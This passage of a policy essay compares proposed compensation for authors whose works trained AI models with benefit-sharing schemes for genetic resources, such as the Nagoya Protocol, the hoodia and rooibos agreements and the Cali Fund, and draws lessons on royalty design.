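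Developers object that a law passed in 2027 should not make them pay for what they did in 2022. They relied on the rules as they understood them, and at least one judge has agreed that the training was lawful. American courts give this objection some weight. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made mining companies pay for lung disease among miners who had already left their jobs. But in 1998 it struck down a law that would have charged Eastern Enterprises for retired miners' health care more than 30 years after the company had stopped mining coal.

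The legislature can avoid much of the difficulty by charging a royalty on what a model earns in 2027 instead of charging for copies made in 2022. The royalty would apply to current business, and a developer that finds it too expensive could withdraw the model. The Lacks estate similarly sued over Thermo Fisher's recent sales, not the 1951 surgery. India's proposal partly takes this form, since it bases its charge on revenue. Like the specimen reopener, the law would also have to cover models trained on an older model's outputs.

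Whether authors and developers would gain from a statutory licence depends partly on whether training is fair use. If training is lawful, authors are owed nothing and any royalty is a gain, but if it is unlawful, the licence may replace a claim worth more than the royalty. Suppose an author thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the courts will find training unlawful and that she would then receive $3,000. Her claim is worth $1,200 on average, before legal costs. A licence that replaced it with $2.80 a year would leave her worse off, while one that paid $214 a year would exceed the value of her claim in less than six years. Developers can make the same calculation, and those that fear a large verdict have the most reason to support a licence with a low rate. The US Copyright Office recommended in 2025 that Congress let voluntary licensing develop before stepping in, which leaves authors'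 claims in place in the meantime.

Any rule that applies only to future training favors companies that have already trained their models. In S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warns that a Republican proposal in the US Senate might exempt existing models and lock in "an oligopoly that would control all future AI". He adds that even those models would be hard to improve, because their owners could train new versions only on works in the public domain.

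Under Alsup's ruling, a start-up that wants the 482,460 books on the Bartz list can buy used copies for about $4.8 million and scan them. If a new law required a licence at HarperCollins's price, the same books would cost $2.4 billion. Anthropic could afford its settlement, which came to about 0.15 percent of investors' valuation of the company earlier in 2026. A start-up with $20 million could not pay for either the settlement or the licences.

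A percentage of revenue is much easier on newcomers, but an established developer has already used the years when it paid nothing to win customers. To remove that advantage, the law could add a charge, payable over several years, on revenue from before it took effect. Because this charge would be openly retroactive, it would be the part of the payment that a court would be most likely to strike down.

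## What benefit-sharing for genetic resources has delivered

Drug and seed companies faced a version of this dispute decades before AI developers did. They earn money from genetic resources, meaning plants, animals, microbes and other living material whose genes may be useful. Much of that material comes from countries and communities that can't tell in advance which leaf or soil sample will prove valuable. Under access and benefit-sharing rules, users of genetic resources share the gains with those who provide them. Governments have had such rules since 1992, long enough to compare what was promised with what has been paid.

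### From free collecting to consent

Until the 1990s, a collector could usually take a plant home without owing anyone anything. In the early 1960s, Eli Lilly began selling two cancer drugs made from the rosy periwinkle, a plant native to Madagascar. Madagascar received nothing. But even a company willing to pay would have had trouble deciding which country to compensate, since the plant had long before spread across the tropics and researchers had studied it because people in Jamaica and the Philippines used it as a folk remedy for diabetes.

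The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) was meant to end the free collecting of genetic resources. Governments adopted it on 22 May 1992 and opened it for signature two weeks later at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro (IISD, 2026). It has 196 members. The United States, home to many of the largest drug and AI companies, signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it is not bound by it.

Under the Convention each state controls the genetic resources on its territory. A company that wants to use them has to:

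1. ask the government for permission and explain what the material is for (prior informed consent)
2. negotiate a contract that both sides accept (mutually agreed terms), which can cover fees, royalties, training or joint research
3. share what it gains, as the contract provides

Enforcement was the weak point. Once a sample had left Peru for a laboratory in Basel, Peruvian officials had little hope of finding out what the company did with it. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since October 2014, makes the user's own government responsible for part of the enforcement. The provider country issues a certificate showing that it gave permission, and the user's country checks that companies on its territory obeyed the provider's rules. In the European Union, for example, when a company finishes developing a product, it must declare that it obeyed those rules. The protocol also covers traditional knowledge,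 such as what an Indigenous community knows about a medicinal plant.

### Merck and INBio

The best-known contract is slightly older than the Convention. In September 1991 the American drug company Merck agreed to pay just over $1 million in cash and equipment to INBio, a non-profit biodiversity institute in Costa Rica. INBio would supply extracts of plants, insects and microbes, and Merck would pay a royalty, at a secret rate, on any drug developed from them. INBio promised the country's national parks 10 percent of the advance and half of any royalties.

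The two sides renewed the contract, then ended it in 1999. Merck brought no drug to market from the samples, so it paid no royalties.

That was the most likely result from the start. Economists have modeled such searches by giving each sample a 12-in-a-million chance of yielding a drug. If Merck tested 10,000 samples at those odds, its chance of at least one success was about 11 percent. Costa Rica did benefit from the advance, laboratory equipment and trained staff. But INBio could not support itself on such deals, and around 2015 it handed its collections over to the state.

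### The San and the hoodia plant

The San, hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa, have long chewed a succulent called hoodia to hold off hunger on journeys. In the 1990s the CSIR, a South African state research council, patented the plant's appetite-suppressing ingredient without asking the San. It licensed the patent to Phytopharm, a small British company, which brought in Pfizer. The San learned of the patent in 2001, when journalists began covering it.

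The San had no contract and, like Henrietta Lacks's family, at first relied mainly on public embarrassment for leverage. This worked quickly, and in March 2003 the CSIR agreed to give them 8 percent of the milestone payments it received and 6 percent of its royalties.

Pfizer dropped the project that year. Unilever took a licence in 2004, hoping to put hoodia in diet products, and withdrew in 2008. In one of its trials, 49 overweight women spent 15 days on either the extract or a placebo. The women on the extract ate no less and lost no more weight than those on the placebo, and their blood pressure rose. By then the San had received less than $100,000, or under a dollar each for a population of about 100,000.

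The contract would have paid the San little even if the drink had sold. They were due 6 percent of the CSIR's royalties, which were a share of Phytopharm's income, which was in turn a share of Unilever's sales. Suppose Unilever had sold $100 million of hoodia drinks a year and paid Phytopharm 5 percent, and Phytopharm had passed on a fifth of that. The CSIR would have received $1 million and the San $60,000, or 0.06 percent of sales. Other companies sold hoodia pills online and paid the San nothing.

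A later agreement did much better. In 2019 the South African rooibos tea industry accepted a levy of 1.5 percent of the price that farmers receive, in recognition of San and Khoi knowledge of the plant. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, about $700,000. Rooibos was already a large crop, so the levy could be charged on existing sales without waiting for a discovery. South African law also required companies to hold a permit and a benefit-sharing agreement, so they could not simply refuse.

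### How many contracts, and at what cost

By late 2025 governments had registered roughly 6,300 certificates under the Nagoya Protocol. India had issued more than half of them, and only about 34 of the 142 countries in the system had issued any. A certificate proves that a user had permission but doesn't record what the user paid. Most contracts are confidential, so nobody can add up the payments.

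Some countries made permission to use their genetic resources so hard to get that they had almost no benefits to share. The Philippines passed the first national access law in 1995, and several years later it had approved only a handful of agreements. The largest sums have often come as research spending. AstraZeneca put more than A$100 million into a programme at Griffith University in Brisbane that screened natural extracts between 1993 and 2007. The company paid for laboratories and scientists regardless of whether the extracts proved useful.

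Negotiation costs explain part of the shortage. The economists estimate that testing one more species gains a drug company about $1,800 on average. If permits, lawyers and travel cost $50,000 per agreement, a deal with a botanist who offers ten species adds $5,000 to the cost of each, which is more than the company expects to gain. A deal with a supplier of 10,000 samples adds only $5 to the cost of each. Contracts therefore suited an institute like INBio far better than a village with one medicinal plant.

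The same paperwork applies to scientists who never expect to sell anything. In 2018 K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues, with 172 co-signatories from 35 countries, wrote in Science that national access laws were keeping biologists from collecting and exchanging specimens. These biologists often identify the species that the Convention is meant to protect. Defenders of the laws correctly answer that a company can later obtain a university's sample, which is why governments were reluctant to exempt academic work. But governments were placing a definite burden on researchers in the hope of royalties that seldom came.

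### How data escaped the contracts

Sequencing machines then made the physical sample less important. Scientists can read any organism's genetic code and store it as a file that others download (John and Chandrashekar, *CBD COP17*, 2026). The treaty's term for such files is digital sequence information. Scientists put them in public databases, partly because journals require it. Access to these databases is free (The Straits Times, *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, 2026).

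A company can now use an organism's genes without obtaining a physical sample. It searches the database for a promising gene, orders a synthetic copy from a DNA manufacturer and puts the copy into yeast or bacteria. Because no sample crosses a border, officials have no opportunity to ask for a contract.

In 2014 a German institute sequenced the genome of an Ebola virus taken from a patient in Guinea and published it. The American company Regeneron used the sequence to develop an antibody treatment that regulators approved in 2020. According to the campaign group Third World Network, the institute's terms for physical samples from Guinea would have required talks about sharing the benefits, but the published sequence had no such terms attached.

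Text on the web is in much the same position. A crawler copies a page without asking, the original stays where it was, and the copy joins millions of others in a model, where it is hard to pick out. AI developers also use the genetic sequences themselves. MGnify and BFD, two of the databases AlphaFold searches for related proteins, consist largely of sequences from microbes collected in soil, seawater and other places around the world.

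Charging for each download would be hard because one search can compare a gene with hundreds of millions of sequences. It would also hurt scientists in poorer countries, who use the databases too. The alternative is to leave the data free and ask the companies that profit from it to pay into a common fund.

### The Cali Fund

Governments agreed in 2022 to create such a fund and worked out the details in 2024 at the Convention's COP16 conference in Cali, Colombia (UN, 2024). The Cali Fund opened in February 2025.

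It works as follows:

- Companies in certain industries should pay 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue a year if they use sequences directly or indirectly. The list includes drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology, plant and animal breeding, and AI services related to sequences.
- Smaller companies are exempt. A company is large enough to pay if, averaged over three years, it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.
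- Universities, public research institutes and public databases pay nothing.
- At least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. The rest supports conservation in developing countries.

Payment is voluntary. By October 2026 the fund had received $7,085: $5,000 from Prozomix, a British enzyme company, $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM and $1,000 from TierraViva AI, also British. Two other companies had promised a total of $3,571. If the three payers used the 0.1 percent rate, their yearly revenues are between $1 million and $5 million. All the fund's money would then have come from companies far below the $50 million threshold, which were not expected to pay.

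Novartis, by contrast, had sales of about $50.3 billion and a net profit of about $11.9 billion in 2024. It would owe $50.3 million on revenue or $119 million on profit. The two formulas give the same amount when profit is a tenth of revenue, so a company with a higher margin will prefer to pay on revenue. A company that makes a loss, as OpenAI did in 2025, would owe nothing if it paid on profit.

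The payment also depends on which company counts:

| Company | Yearly revenue | At 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Novartis, 2024 | $50.3 billion | $50.3 million |
| Alphabet, 2024 | $350 billion | $350 million |
| Isomorphic Labs, upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis | $82.5 million | $82,500 |

Isomorphic may not owe even $82,500. Spread over three years, that income averages $27.5 million a year, which is below the sales threshold, and the company has no profit. It would therefore exceed only the asset threshold and count as too small to pay, even though it has raised billions of dollars from investors. Thresholds designed for ordinary firms work badly for AI companies, which often have a great deal of money long before they have sales.

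### Why companies don't pay

A company that pays gets little more than a certificate meant to show that it has met its obligations for sequence data. It can't be sure that national authorities will accept the certificate, so it might have to pay again. Novartis would be spending $50 million a year without that assurance. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told The Straits Times that no country has a law encouraging companies to contribute, or is even discussing one. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French research institute, pointed out that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't.

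The drug industry also objects to the design. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, report that the industry's international federation, the IFPMA, called the rates "premature" and "commercially unrealistic" and asked that companies choose their own. It also wanted guarantees that payments to the fund would replace anything owed for sequences under national law and that the fund would stay voluntary. The UK BioIndustry Association, which has about 600 member companies, thought the fund's expected income "unrealistically high".

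Some of these objections are fair. The IFPMA argues that the fund rests on wrong assumptions about how companies discover drugs, and many modern drugs do act on human proteins. The Convention doesn't cover human genes, so a company may earn billions from a product that owes little to any country's biodiversity. Companies also risk paying twice. But the rate of 0.1 percent of revenue already makes a rough allowance for products that owe nothing to genetic sequences. For a company with Novartis's profit margin, it comes to about 0.4 percent of profit.

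The demand to let each company set its own rate is much weaker, because the companies already can. Three of them have paid.

Industry representatives have had plenty of chances to put their case, but in October 2026 the fund still had no large payer. In March 2026, about 40 people from governments, industry and Indigenous groups met privately in Leuven, Belgium, to discuss the fund, according to a committee report published by CBD. Sherrington, Carlile and Wear (2026), in *UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List*, found hundreds of industry representatives at the October conference. The organisers had removed company names from the published list, so outsiders couldn't easily check which potential payers were trying to change the rules.

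### What Yerevan decided

That conference, COP17, met in Yerevan, Armenia. Two days before its planned end, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* still asked ministers whether the fund should start operating immediately or wait for better rules, and whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on revenue from products that use sequences.

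Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries adopted all the major texts at the final session. The terms described here come from the president's draft, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, and delegates may have changed details before adopting it.

The draft keeps the contribution rates at 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. A new working group, if it gets funding, would study other options for the next conference, in Quito in 2028. One option is to charge companies only on sales of products and services that use sequences. Brazil already has a similar product charge for its own genetic resources, normally 1 percent of net revenue from the product. If a fifth of Novartis's sales came from products that use sequences, it would owe the Cali Fund about $10 million at the 0.1 percent rate, instead of $50.3 million. Somebody would have to decide which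 drugs count.

The fund would also start issuing yearly certificates on a temporary basis. Governments would still be submitting views on what legal effect a certificate should have, so companies would not know what they were buying.

On money going out, the fund could pay nothing before the 2028 conference unless it had collected $150 million. That is about 21,000 times what it had in October, though three companies the size of Novartis could supply it in one year. The draft has a formula for dividing that first money. With exactly $150 million, it would work like this:

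| Recipients | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries, in equal parts | 20% of the first half | $15 million |
| Developing countries, with more for poorer ones | 10% of the first half | $7.5 million |
| Developing countries, by an index of their biodiversity | 70% of the first half | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developing countries | 90% of the second half | $67.5 million |
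| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | 10% of the second half | $7.5 million |

The formula avoids the periwinkle problem because no country has to prove which sequences came from its territory. It pays countries mainly for the biodiversity they have now, so a country that supplied thousands of useful sequences gets no more than a similar one that supplied none. Communities could receive their half directly or through their governments, depending on national law. Governments that distrust their Indigenous minorities may well choose to have the money go through them.

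A coalition of civil society groups asked in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that provider countries and communities have a real voice in how genetic sequences are made, accessed, governed and used. An Lambrechts of Greenpeace told Sherrington and Healy that voluntary contributions "are simply not delivering".

The official summary of the conference, CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists nearly $2 billion in new money for biodiversity and doesn't mention the Cali Fund. The money's sources include government contributions and a scheme to attract private investors.

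### Seeds, oceans and viruses

Other international schemes share the gains from genetic material in different ways:

| Scheme | Who pays | How much | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant treaty | Breeders who sell a restricted variety made from shared seed | 0.77% of its sales | In force since 2004, first royalty in 2018 |
| Influenza framework | Companies that use the World Health Organization's flu network | $28 million a year between them | Running since 2011 |
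| High seas treaty | Developed countries, and perhaps companies later | Half as much again as their dues to the treaty's budget | In force since January 2026 |
| Pandemic agreement | Manufacturers that join | 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make in a pandemic | Adopted in May 2025, not in force |

The plant treaty covers 64 food and fodder crops. A breeder who wants seed from a public collection accepts a standard contract instead of negotiating one. This has worked very well for distributing seed, with millions of samples sent out, but not for collecting payments. A breeder owes the royalty of 0.77 percent of sales only if it stops others from using the new variety for research and breeding, as some patents do. Otherwise payment is voluntary. The first compulsory royalty arrived 14 years after the treaty took effect. A vegetable seed company paid $119,083, which implies sales of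 about $15.5 million. Governments have tried for years to replace the royalty with a subscription that breeders would pay from the start, but they again failed to agree in Lima in November 2025.

The flu framework has the best record of regular payment. Vaccine makers need new virus samples because flu changes every year, and the World Health Organization's network of laboratories supplies them. In return, the companies together pay half of the network's estimated cost, and a formula divides the bill between them. Nobody has to trace a vaccine's profits to a country. A company that refused to pay would risk losing its supply of viruses.

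The high seas treaty applies to the ocean beyond any country's control, where there is no provider state to ask for consent. Researchers must announce their collecting trips, and each batch of samples gets an identifier that stays with the sequences made from it. If this works, a sequence could be traced to its source years later. Governments have not yet decided whether companies will pay royalties or milestone payments.

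Under the pandemic agreement, manufacturers would contribute goods, donating at least half of their 20 percent and selling the rest to the World Health Organization at affordable prices. Governments left the detailed rules on sharing pathogens to an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. The agreement can't open for signature without the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Countries where new viruses appear want firm promises before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries want fast access with few conditions. Each group thinks it will lose leverage if it commits first.

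### What AI contributors can learn

The advance is the only money certain to have reached Costa Rica. A museum or newspaper that licenses an archive to an AI developer should ask for an advance it would accept as its only payment, since most royalties of this kind never pay out.

The hoodia and rooibos agreements differ mainly in how close to the final sale the payee is. Under the hoodia contract, three companies or agencies took their share before the San did. An illustrator is in the same position if a picture library licenses her work to a dataset company, which then sells it to a developer. Her contract should give her a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer pays, rather than a percentage of what the picture library receives.

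Standard terms spread the cost of bargaining over many exchanges. Suppliers have sent out millions of samples under the plant treaty's single contract, while separate negotiations left small suppliers out. An authors' association could offer AI developers a similar contract for small collections. The fee could be due at the start, because the treaty's royalty took 14 years to produce its first payment.

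The results for researchers show the risk of making compensation rules for AI too broad. If every copy of a text needs a permit, a graduate student studying dialects will have the same paperwork as a company with a billion users. The Cali Fund handles this better than the national laws do, because it exempts public research and leaves the data open.

The Cali Fund has raised $7,085 at a voluntary rate set by 196 governments. A voluntary rate raises almost nothing if refusing to pay has no consequences. The flu framework works because companies need the next virus sample, and South Africa's rooibos levy was backed by a permit requirement. News publishers have similar leverage over AI developers, who need their new articles, but essayists whose work is already in the models don't, so they need a law or a court to make developers pay.

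A scheme for AI that copied the Cali Fund's size test could exempt developers that have billions from investors but little revenue. It would be safer to count a company as large if it passes any one of the test's three thresholds.

### Where the comparison fails

Most of the money in benefit-sharing schemes for genetic resources is meant for conservation, and it goes to the people who look after forests now, whether or not their ancestors supplied the useful plant. A fund for writers would have nothing comparable to conserve. It could pay for new writing, as Arthur Mensch's proposed levy would, but many authors would see that as giving their money to someone else.

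Authors can also sue for copyright infringement, a right that providers of genetic sequences usually lack. A licence protects an AI developer from a lawsuit that might cost $3,000 a book, which makes it worth far more to a company than a Cali Fund certificate. The fund's failure therefore doesn't prove that AI developers would ignore voluntary licences, and HarperCollins has already sold some.

Drugs and seeds take ten years or more to develop and most candidates fail, which is why so many royalty agreements paid nothing. AI companies, by contrast, already have billions in revenue, so a share of revenue would pay from the first year, as the levy on rooibos did.

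Finally, the Cali Fund has to persuade thousands of companies in half a dozen industries to contribute, and its largest potential payers include firms in a country that never joined the Convention. By contrast, a few developers earn most of the revenue from general-purpose AI. A rule that applied wherever they sell their products could reach them even if their home government stayed out, provided the market was too large for them to leave.
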